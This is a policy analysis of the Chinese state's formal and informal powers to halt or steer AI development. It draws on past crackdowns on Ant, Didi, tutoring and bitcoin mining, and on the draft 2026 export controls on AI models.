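The promise became stronger in 2026, but no law followed. In May the State Council said it would accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Yet none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year is about AI, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). "Comprehensive legislation" may not mean a single law, since the plan also mentions separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms.

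In March, the national legislature's annual report promised a law against cross-border corruption but only more research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. Lawmakers passed the corruption law on 6 November and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization the same day, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those they adopted. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says several groups of academics have proposed drafts of an AI law, but the government has published no official draft.

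China's closest thing to a general AI law is Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. It gives companies no detailed duties, but ministries can cite it as a basis for new rules.

Beijing could regulate training without waiting for a general law. The generative AI measures took effect four months after their first draft, and the rules on human-like AI took about seven. The same agencies could remove the research exemption just as quickly. A law would still help, because it could set heavy penalties and give one agency clear authority over training.

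### Informal powers

Officials can apply informal pressure at any stage of development. An official can ask a company to delay a training run, and the exemption in Article 2 would not protect a founder who refused. Outsiders know much less about these informal powers, especially over AI laboratories, than about published rules.

**Party committees.** The Party's constitution requires a branch wherever three or more full members work, and company law requires companies to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. Large internet groups such as Alibaba and Tencent have Party committees. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before managers take them, while in a private company it has a weaker formal role, promoting Party policy and monitoring compliance with the law. A committee in a private company gives the Party information and a way to pass on its wishes,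 but there is little public evidence that one has changed what a private AI laboratory trains.

During the 2020 to 2022 crackdown, state bodies used small shareholdings to obtain board seats at some technology companies. In the best-known case, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In early 2023, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. People often call such stakes "golden shares" because they carry more influence than their size suggests.

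Both subsidiaries deal with online content, so the stakes are weak evidence of state control over frontier research. The national AI fund's stake of about 2% in DeepSeek would give it little voting power. The stake would matter more if it came with a board seat or a veto, but DeepSeek is private and doesn't publish its investors' rights.

**Summonses.** When regulators want a company to change course, they call in its executives for a talk (约谈, *yuetan*). The practice is partly formal. Under Article 29 of the rules on human-like AI, the CAC and other agencies can interview a provider's legal representative or principal officer if a service poses a serious risk, and the company must then correct the problem. The legal basis is well documented, but the content of the meetings is usually secret.

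**Pressure on founders.** Chinese law allows the authorities to stop a citizen from leaving the country on national security grounds. The State Council planned to submit an amendment to the exit and entry law in 2026. Officials can also investigate a founder's taxes or business dealings. The best-known examples involving technology founders come from the crackdown, while evidence about AI founders comes mostly from press reports with unnamed sources. Such pressure would be most effective at a company that depends heavily on one person, as DeepSeek does on Liang.

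Informal powers work best against a few well-known companies whose leaders live in China. They would work less well as a permanent limit on training, because each company would have to guess what officials wanted and whether its rivals were also holding back. A halt lasting years would probably need a published rule.

### Which powers could halt development?

The table gives the strongest effect each power could plausibly have, even if Beijing has never used it that way. Three could halt training at a company: control of chips, an order to suspend business and direct pressure on its leaders. None of the three was designed to limit AI capabilities, and only the suspension order has a detailed legal procedure.

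| Power | Stage | Strongest effect | Evidence from AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports and allocation | Chips | Halt, once a company's existing chips are too few | Limits on H200 imports, to favour Chinese chips |
| Suspension of business under general laws | All | Halt | Little; most known cases involve internet platforms |
| Summonses and pressure on founders | All | Halt | Mostly press reports; the legal basis for summonses is public |
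| Generative AI measures and tests | Release, with checks on data | Restrict | Strong; Baidu waited months to release ERNIE |
| Algorithm registration | Release and use | Restrict | Strong; routine since 2022 |
| Rules on human-like AI | Release and use | Restrict | Strong; ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew features |
| Ethics review | Training and release | Restrict, by blocking high-risk projects | Little so far; new in 2026 |
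| Export licences and investment review | Funding and release | Restrict | Manus; the new export rules are still a draft |
| State shareholdings with board seats | All | Restrict | Clear at ByteDance, unclear at DeepSeek |
| Party committees | All | Redirect | They exist at large groups; their effect on research is unclear |
| State investment and computing vouchers | Funding and chips | Redirect | Strong; many companies receive them |
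| Policy on AI agents | Use | Redirect | Little so far; issued in May 2026 |

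## What happened when Beijing stopped technology companies before?

When Beijing acted against Ant Group, Didi, for-profit tutoring and cryptocurrency mining, its orders took effect within days or months. Some mining continued secretly, and in 2026 China still had an estimated 12% of the world's mining capacity. These cases are good evidence that the Party-state can shut down a company or an industry, but weaker evidence that it would shut down AGI research, because it considered tutoring and mining harmful but wants more capable AI.

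### Ant and Didi

Ant, the payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, planned to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise at least $34 billion, more than any share offering before it. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised Chinese financial regulation. Four regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering the next day.

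Regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant arranged huge numbers of small loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and other investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published on the day of the summons would have required online lenders to supply at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Outsiders can't tell how much this concern mattered compared with Ma's speech.

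The order worked completely, because Ant could not list without approval. Ant's payment app kept running, and its owners bore most of the cost. The offering had valued Ant at more than $300 billion, but a share buyback in July 2023 valued it at about $79 billion. That month regulators fined the company 7.12 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and signalled that the case was over. By then Ma had given up control of Ant. In February 2025 Xi invited him to a meeting with entrepreneurs, which DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also attended.

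Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still book rides.

Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, after its shares had lost more than 80% of their value. The CAC fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) that July and let it register new users again in January 2023, a year and a half after the first order. The more lasting change was a rule, in force since February 2022, that requires a platform holding data on more than a million users to undergo a cybersecurity review before it can list abroad.

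Ant and Didi were part of a wider campaign that, according to Singer and Sheehan, also included a $2.8 billion antitrust fine for Alibaba. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, by press estimates. Some of that loss was due to rising American interest rates and the economic damage from China's Covid lockdowns.

### School tutoring

On 24 July 2021 the Party and the State Council ordered tutoring companies that taught school subjects to children in compulsory education to become non-profit. They also banned these companies from raising money on stock markets, taking foreign investment or teaching at weekends and during holidays. Officials blamed tutoring for exhausting children and making them expensive to raise.

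The education ministry reported that the number of tutoring centres covered by the order fell from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000 by February 2022. New Oriental, one of the largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people. Of the four orders, this one led to the most job losses, and it came shortly before youth unemployment became a national problem.

The ban was more effective at closing companies than at ending tutoring. Parents hired private teachers, often at higher prices, and within two months the ministry prohibited tutors from posing as live-in domestic staff. The government softened its tone in August 2024, when the State Council included education and training among the services it wanted people to spend more on, but it did not lift the ban on for-profit teaching of school subjects.

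### How did Beijing shut down cryptocurrency mining?

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess at the solution to a mathematical puzzle. Whoever's machine finds it first adds a block of transactions to a public ledger and receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses the machines make per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses. Mining machines can't train AI models, but a large mine, like an AI data centre, is a building full of specialised chips that needs a lot of cheap electricity.

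Beijing had discouraged cryptocurrency mining for years, but some remote local governments welcomed it for the revenue (Fortune, 2021). In Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, one company ran 160,000 machines between 2017 and 2020 and used 10% of the city's electricity. According to Silicon UK, which cites state television, the city's Party chief, Xiao Yi, disguised the operation as a cloud computing business, had departments fabricate statistics and told the company to "put up a performance" for inspectors. A court sentenced him to life in prison in August 2023 (Caixin, *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining*, 2023). He had also taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, so his sentence doesn't show how severely a court would punish an official only for hiding miners.

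The crackdown began on 21 May 2021, when a State Council committee chaired by Vice Premier Liu He promised action against mining and trading, according to Reuters' *China vows to crack down on bitcoin mining, trading activities* (2021). Provinces carried it out within weeks:

- On 9 June the government of Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told officials in one industrial park to close its mines by 2 pm that day. The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down after China's crackdown* (2021) adds that Qinghai province issued its own order on the same date.
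- On 18 June Sichuan, which had been lenient and had plenty of hydropower, ordered all mining to stop. The provincial branch of the state-owned power company State Grid demanded the closure of 26 suspected projects within two days, according to Verdict.
- One of the Sichuan documents gave officials until 25 June to finish their inspections, as Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reported.

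The detailed national rules came last, on 24 September, when the NDRC, the state planning agency, published a notice with ten other bodies. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), power generators could not supply miners, nobody could start a new project, and Beijing would judge local governments partly on how well they enforced the rules. Existing mines had to pay at least 0.30 yuan extra per kilowatt-hour while they wound down. Sichuan charged 2 yuan extra, more than twice the normal commercial price. Courts began to treat mining contracts as void, so a miner whose partner broke an agreement could no longer sue for lost profits.

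Investigators then searched for miners who had stayed. Most machines connect to a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the rewards. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) explains that these connections reveal a machine's internet address, which can lead investigators to an electricity account. Officials in Jiangsu province found about 4,500 suspicious addresses, and roughly a fifth belonged to public institutions.

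*More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November the NDRC said it would focus its crackdown on industrial-scale cryptocurrency mining and state-owned entities. A notice from Shanghai's economy and planning commissions (上海市经济信息化委, 2022) required data centre operators in the city to inspect their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

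### How much mining came back?

The best-known estimates of each country's share of bitcoin mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It bases them on what mining pools report about where their connected machines appear to be. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, says the four pools that took part covered about 37% of the network.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software miners install, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its methods differ from Cambridge's, so the last three rows of the table don't exactly continue the Cambridge series.

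| Date | China's estimated share of world mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Luxor |
| First quarter of 2026 | 11.7% | Luxor |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Luxor |

China's share of mining had already dropped from 75.5% to 46% before the ban, so the ban can explain only the later fall to zero. The zero is also misleading, because miners can use a virtual private network (VPN) to make a machine in Sichuan look as if it were in Ireland, and many probably did.

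The world's total hashrate is better evidence, because miners can't change it by disguising their location. It fell by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*) and reached its lowest point on 27 June, five weeks after the committee's statement. If China still had about 46% of the total when the crackdown began, roughly four-fifths of China's capacity went offline.

The jump to 22% in September is misleading for the same reason as the zero. In *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says miners probably could not have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many had never stopped, but hid behind foreign servers until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones, which are closer, so they lose fewer rewards. The reported shares of Ireland and Germany, where Cambridge knows of no significant mining, fell over the following months, as expected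 if Chinese miners had been using servers there.

Hidden mining also grew. Cambridge's figures imply that Chinese capacity rose from about 30 EH/s in September 2021 to about 40 EH/s in January 2022. Luxor estimates Chinese capacity at 115 EH/s for the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as the whole world had in August 2021, although newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity.

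TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that industry sources place much of this activity in Xinjiang, though no public data show where in China it is. The authorities there acted again in December 2025, when about 400,000 machines went offline. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) estimates that Chinese capacity fell from 145 to 125 EH/s in a quarter but was still 14% higher than a year earlier. The third-quarter edition (Philpot, 2026) says enforcement in Xinjiang was still reducing hidden capacity. But China's hashrate fell by about 4% that quarter, less than the world's 6.3%, so low bitcoin prices could explain the decline without any new raids.

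The government has not relaxed the mining ban. A February 2026 notice replaced the 2021 rules on cryptocurrency trading but kept the requirement to close existing mines and prohibit new ones, according to 廖 and 夏 (*中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, 2026). Hidden mining continues because it is profitable and hard to find, and eliminating the last tenth of an industry takes constant effort from local officials.

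The ban cost China little by the government's own account, since the NDRC's notice said mining contributed little to the economy. Some poor regions lost revenue. According to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*, the government planned to compensate them with new data centres. Much of the industry moved abroad. Between April and August 2021, America's share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%. By the end of the year, the global hashrate had almost fully recovered. The ban may even have increased bitcoin's worldwide emissions, because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower.

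### How closely do these cases resemble AGI work?

In each case, Beijing used a form of control that it could also use against AI developers. But it valued tutoring and cryptocurrency mining less than it values AI, and it let Ant and Didi stay in business.

| Case | What officials controlled | How they saw the activity | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Permission to list | Useful, but a risk to banks | Blocking a developer's share listing |
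| Didi | App stores and new registrations | Useful, but a risk to data security | Removing a chatbot from app stores |
| Tutoring | Company status and access to capital | A burden on families | Banning commercial AI laboratories |
| Mining | Electricity and sites | Wasteful | Closing AI data centres |

Blocking a listing or an app would hurt a developer without necessarily stopping its research. The order against tutoring is closer to a halt, because it removed the profit motive from a whole industry at once. But unlike a tutor, who can work alone, a frontier developer needs a large staff and thousands of chips.

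The crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is the closest physical precedent for halting AI training. State-owned power companies and provincial governments closed large computing sites within weeks, before the detailed national rules existed. AI training would be harder to hide in one respect. An owner can scatter a thousand mining machines because each works by itself, but the chips in a training run have to work together and can't be scattered in the same way.

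In other respects AI would be harder to stop. The 2021 notice told officials to distinguish mining from big data and cloud computing, which the government wanted to protect. To halt AGI, they would have to find the unwanted training inside data centres that Beijing has encouraged them to build, some of which also serve hospitals and factories. Xiao Yi protected a mine that Beijing disliked, and a local leader would have more reason to protect an AI company that brings in tax revenue and fits national policy.

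None of the four cases shows Beijing giving up a technology it considered essential to competing with the United States. Halting AGI would require that, and China would lose much more than it did by giving up mining.

### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

Singer and Sheehan link tighter control to a strong economy as well as to technological confidence, because a government can then tolerate harming some of its companies.

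In 2021 the state of the economy and of Chinese technology both favoured control. The economy grew by 8.4%, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. By the end of 2022 both conditions had reversed. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, growth for the year was 3.1% by their figures, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% the following June. Since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Chinese technology has looked strong while the economy has stayed weak. They say this is the first time since 2017 that the two have moved in opposite directions, which makes Beijing's next step harder to predict.

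The CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI after ChatGPT came out, which mostly supports the argument. But it released the draft five months after ChatGPT, when Chinese leaders already knew they were behind, so feeling weak did not immediately make regulators lenient.

Beijing had also begun to ease its campaign against internet companies before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022 Liu He's committee promised policies to support markets, and in April the Politburo called for completing the campaign. Lockdowns and falling share prices explain that change better than any technological gap does. Until 2025, confidence and growth rose and fell together, so we can't tell from the earlier history which mattered more.

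Singer and Sheehan themselves suggest another reason for the lighter treatment of chatbots. A social media post can reach millions of people, while a chatbot answers one user, so a forbidden statement about Tiananmen does less damage when it comes from a chatbot. Regulators may have relaxed because they came to see chatbots as less dangerous to the Party and had learned how to control them. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan treat the faster approvals as a sign of growing confidence, which in this case made regulators more permissive.

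Controls have multiplied since early 2025, as the argument predicts. Zhejiang province reportedly began to screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of the company's staff handed in their passports. Rules on labelling AI content and on human-like AI followed, along with the draft export licences. But nothing so far resembles Beijing's treatment of Ant. Regulators let Z.ai and MiniMax list in Hong Kong, and companies have continued to train larger models.

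Many of the new controls are also meant to keep technology and people in China. A government might impose such controls because it felt strong and had something worth protecting, or because it felt threatened by American export controls, so they don't show which is true of Beijing.

A rival explanation is that each crackdown responded to a particular problem: risky loans at Ant, the security of Didi's data, the cost of raising children, and electricity wasted on bitcoin. This explains the choice of targets better than national confidence does. In 2021 Beijing dismantled the tutoring industry while it kept buying facial recognition systems, a field in which Chinese companies were far stronger. But the particular problems don't explain why so many orders came within a single year. The timing is more convincingly explained by the healthy economy and the politics of the time, including Xi's "common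 prosperity" campaign against inequality and the Party's centenary in July 2021.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about AGI. If confidence matters more, the risk of a crackdown rises as Chinese models catch up with American ones. If particular harms matter more, Beijing could act while it was still behind, but only once it saw frontier AI as a danger. Approvals for automated driving slowed after the Xiaomi crash even though the government also wants to lead that industry, which supports the second explanation.

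## How is Beijing steering AI companies now?

Since 2025 Beijing has told AI companies which chips to avoid, discouraged their leading staff from visiting the United States, reversed the sale of a start-up to Meta and proposed export licences for the most advanced models. These measures affect where Chinese AI technology can go and what hardware it runs on, but no published measure limits how capable a model may be.

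### Which chips can companies buy?

The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip that Washington had just allowed the company to sell to China again. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government published none of this guidance, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources.

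Data centres that receive state money face a firmer rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new ones could use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the Financial Times reported that local governments in some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used them.

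Pressure to use Chinese chips has disrupted training at DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company, after it released R1, to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, and the problems delayed the model's release. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's to run the finished model, which is easier than training it.

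By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance were instead training their newest models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could rent Nvidia chips, the same newspaper reported. American export controls were the main reason, but Beijing's guidance was another.

Beijing has made exceptions for the companies that train the largest models. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. In mid-January Chinese customs officers said the chip could not enter the country. By the end of that month, according to Reuters, officials had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and had conditionally approved purchases by DeepSeek. Those 400,000 chips would provide nearly as much computing power as all the 910C chips Huawei planned to make in 2026. But the permission came with conditions, and Nvidia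 told investors in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

Beijing's main aim was probably to give Chinese chip makers a guaranteed market. It was strictest with state-funded data centres, which train few of the leading models, whereas a government that wanted to slow frontier training would have refused these four companies first. Officials seem to have accepted slower training at companies such as DeepSeek as a side effect, within limits.

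### Can AI researchers leave China?

Most Chinese AI executives can travel abroad, but the authorities have discouraged prominent ones from visiting the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials feared travellers might reveal confidential information, and that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in 2018. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned.

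The DeepSeek employees who reportedly handed in their passports faced tighter limits, but it is unclear how much of this was the government's decision and how much was the company's.

Travel limits help keep knowledge in China, but they don't change what researchers work on. They may also discourage Chinese researchers in America, whom Beijing would like to attract, from returning, since they might find it hard to leave again.

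### How did Beijing undo Meta's purchase of Manus?

Manus is an agent that carries out tasks such as research and building websites. Its developer started in China and then moved to Singapore, which did not protect the sale from Chinese regulators:

- In March 2025 the company released Manus. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it soon afterwards.
- In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed much of its staff in China.
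- In late December Meta announced that it was buying the company. Press reports put the price at more than $2 billion.
- On 8 January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment.
- In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China.
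- In April the office for security reviews of foreign investment, which the NDRC leads, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it.

Manus's agent ran largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, so the sale would not have given Meta a leading Chinese model. Beijing was probably more worried about the precedent. If the sale had gone through, other founders could have developed a product in China, moved to Singapore and sold the company to an American buyer.

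Regulators had already become stricter about such transfers. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide for AI companies going abroad, say that since 2025 officials have looked beyond formal changes of ownership and more closely at what technology actually leaves China. Still, the Manus decision came four months after the deal and relied on a power to review investments. An export rule would let officials stop a similar sale before it happened.

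### The meetings of July 2026

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that by July, regulators led by the commerce ministry were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about such a rule, which would limit transfers of technology abroad. Chip companies also took part, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

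Capacity's *China reportedly weighs up AI and chip export controls* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the ideas under discussion included limits on sending important training data abroad and on foreign users downloading model weights. Officials also wanted to prevent Western companies from buying leading start-ups. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that the restrictions could have covered closed and unreleased models as well as open-weight ones.

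A broad ban on foreign access would have cut off the customers who help pay for Chinese research. The October draft was much milder, and the commerce ministry says it took the main companies' views into account. The companies' objections may have changed the draft, but the July reports may also have described options the ministry never favoured.

### What is in Announcement No. 48?

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

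The ministries have used the catalogue in a software dispute before. In 2020 they added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ByteDance would therefore need Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

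Six of the 23 AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table groups the entries by field, following Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Field | Export prohibited | Export licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of the most advanced models |
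| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Technology for planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set thresholds |
| Cybersecurity | AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection | AI that helps to find software flaws |
| Media and language | Some systems for checking whether media is genuine | Very accurate deepfake detectors; voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
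| Chips and clusters | None | Some AI and memory chip designs; technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips together |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. "Important data" is a wider category, which the CAC defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The entries on data apply even if the data never leaves China, so a company that trains a model on important data may need a licence to send only the weights abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the entry on important data. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the company takes security precautions, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data has not substantially improved core research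 capability in its field.

In the commerce ministry's Q&A, officials said the AI entries were meant to keep dangerous tools, such as software that writes its own malicious code, away from people who might attack defence or government systems. They said the entries were also meant to encourage open-source development and international cooperation. In Global Times's English version, the spokesperson said the controls would "ensure that AI remains under human control".

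According to ChinaTalk, a third reason is to protect intellectual property, which explains the entries on frontier models, chip designs and clusters. Xi said in a 2020 speech to a study session that protecting intellectual property affects national security, so Chinese officials don't treat the two as separate aims.

AI is an unusual addition to the catalogue. According to ChinaTalk, the catalogue has in recent years mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. When the ministries added battery technologies in July 2025, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) interpreted the change as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. But Chinese AI models are still months behind American ones. The ministries may be protecting Chinese companies' lead in open-weight models,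 or they may want to set the rules before China catches up.

### Which models would need a licence?

The entry on the most advanced models covers their "core technology". That includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for training the model or running it faster. The entry applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests:

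- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten when the company exports it. The ranking may be for overall performance, a specialised skill, number of calls, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

According to The Straits Times, the parameter test applies to models trained on important data. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat parameter count and important data as separate entries, so on their reading a large model trained entirely on public text would still need a licence.

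The parameter test will matter more than the compute test for now. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last name suggests a model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion of them at a time. At roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, training this model would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after about 175 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and training the newer model on that many would take only about 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

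A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, perhaps with little loss of performance. But few developers seem likely to stay below the threshold for long. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict. The draft names no ranking body, and published rankings often differ. The company could also need a licence for a model one month but not the next if newer models push it out of the top ten.

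Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show how the tests would work in practice:

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| 2 trillion parameters | Met, with 2.8 trillion | Not met |
| Global top ten | Met in July 2026, when it was third on the Artificial Analysis index; may have changed since | Possibly met, for example on number of calls |
| Licence for the published weights | Not needed, because they are already public | Not needed, because they are already public |
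| Licence for unpublished training code | Needed | Needed only if the model is in a top ten |

The draft would therefore do little about the Chinese models that foreigners already use. It would matter more for the next generation, and for the training methods that companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have kept to themselves. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed 2 trillion parameters.

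### How could a company still sell its model abroad?

According to the commerce ministry's Q&A, the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreign customer who uses a model through an app or API never gets the weights, so the ministry doesn't count this as exporting the model. The next table applies the same principle to a restricted model that its developer has not yet published.

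| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app or website | No export licence needed |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | No export licence needed |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Publishes the weights as open source | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence needed |
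| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence needed |

With an automatic licence, the company could export almost as soon as it filed the paperwork. The ministry promises the same treatment to companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made there or do joint research with foreign resources. It also promises extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has set up.

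Under the first two rows, most Chinese developers could keep earning money abroad the way they do now. A company such as Z.ai could still sell API access to foreign programmers even if its next model met all three tests. But it would have less freedom to install an unpublished model for a foreign bank that wanted to keep its data in-house.

A developer that wanted to give its weights to one foreign customer would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, but it could get a licence automatically if it released the same weights as open source. This difference makes sense if the ministries mainly want to stop private deals that give one foreign company an advantage, or if they value the influence that widely used Chinese models bring. It makes less sense as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

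Companies can't rely on these arrangements yet. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the automatic licences are still proposals. It is also unclear how the rules would treat Alibaba and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia. The two companies reportedly rent data centres there from foreign operators, but the easier treatment is for centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves. Alibaba and ByteDance might still qualify through the provision for joint research.

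### What has already taken effect?

The licences are a proposal, but the announcement immediately required companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that were already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

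經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the transactions that companies must register: transfers of ownership abroad, licences for foreigners to use Chinese technology, changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies. Companies must give details of the buyer, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

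Registration under the new rules informs the ministry of an export but is not a licence, so the company does not have to wait for approval. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open-source releases and code shared within a corporate group. If so, DeepSeek might have to tell the ministry before publishing its next model.

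ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed a registration requirement alongside a draft. It thinks the ministries want to learn what companies export before deciding what to license. The CAC's algorithm register served a similar purpose.

The third kind of transaction would have covered the Manus sale. ChinaTalk says that under the final rules a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had first moved to Singapore. Officials could then block such a sale without bringing the founders to Beijing or waiting for an investment review.

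### When will the rules become final?

Comments closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final text by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, says the ministries will settle the scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes the controls as a proposal, though both law firms may have written their guides in November.

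A wait of several months before the AI rules become final would be normal. The previous revision took from 2 January to 15 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). At that pace, the AI rules would be final in late April 2027. The revision before that took about a year, from the end of 2022 to 21 December 2023. A similar wait would put the final text in autumn 2027.

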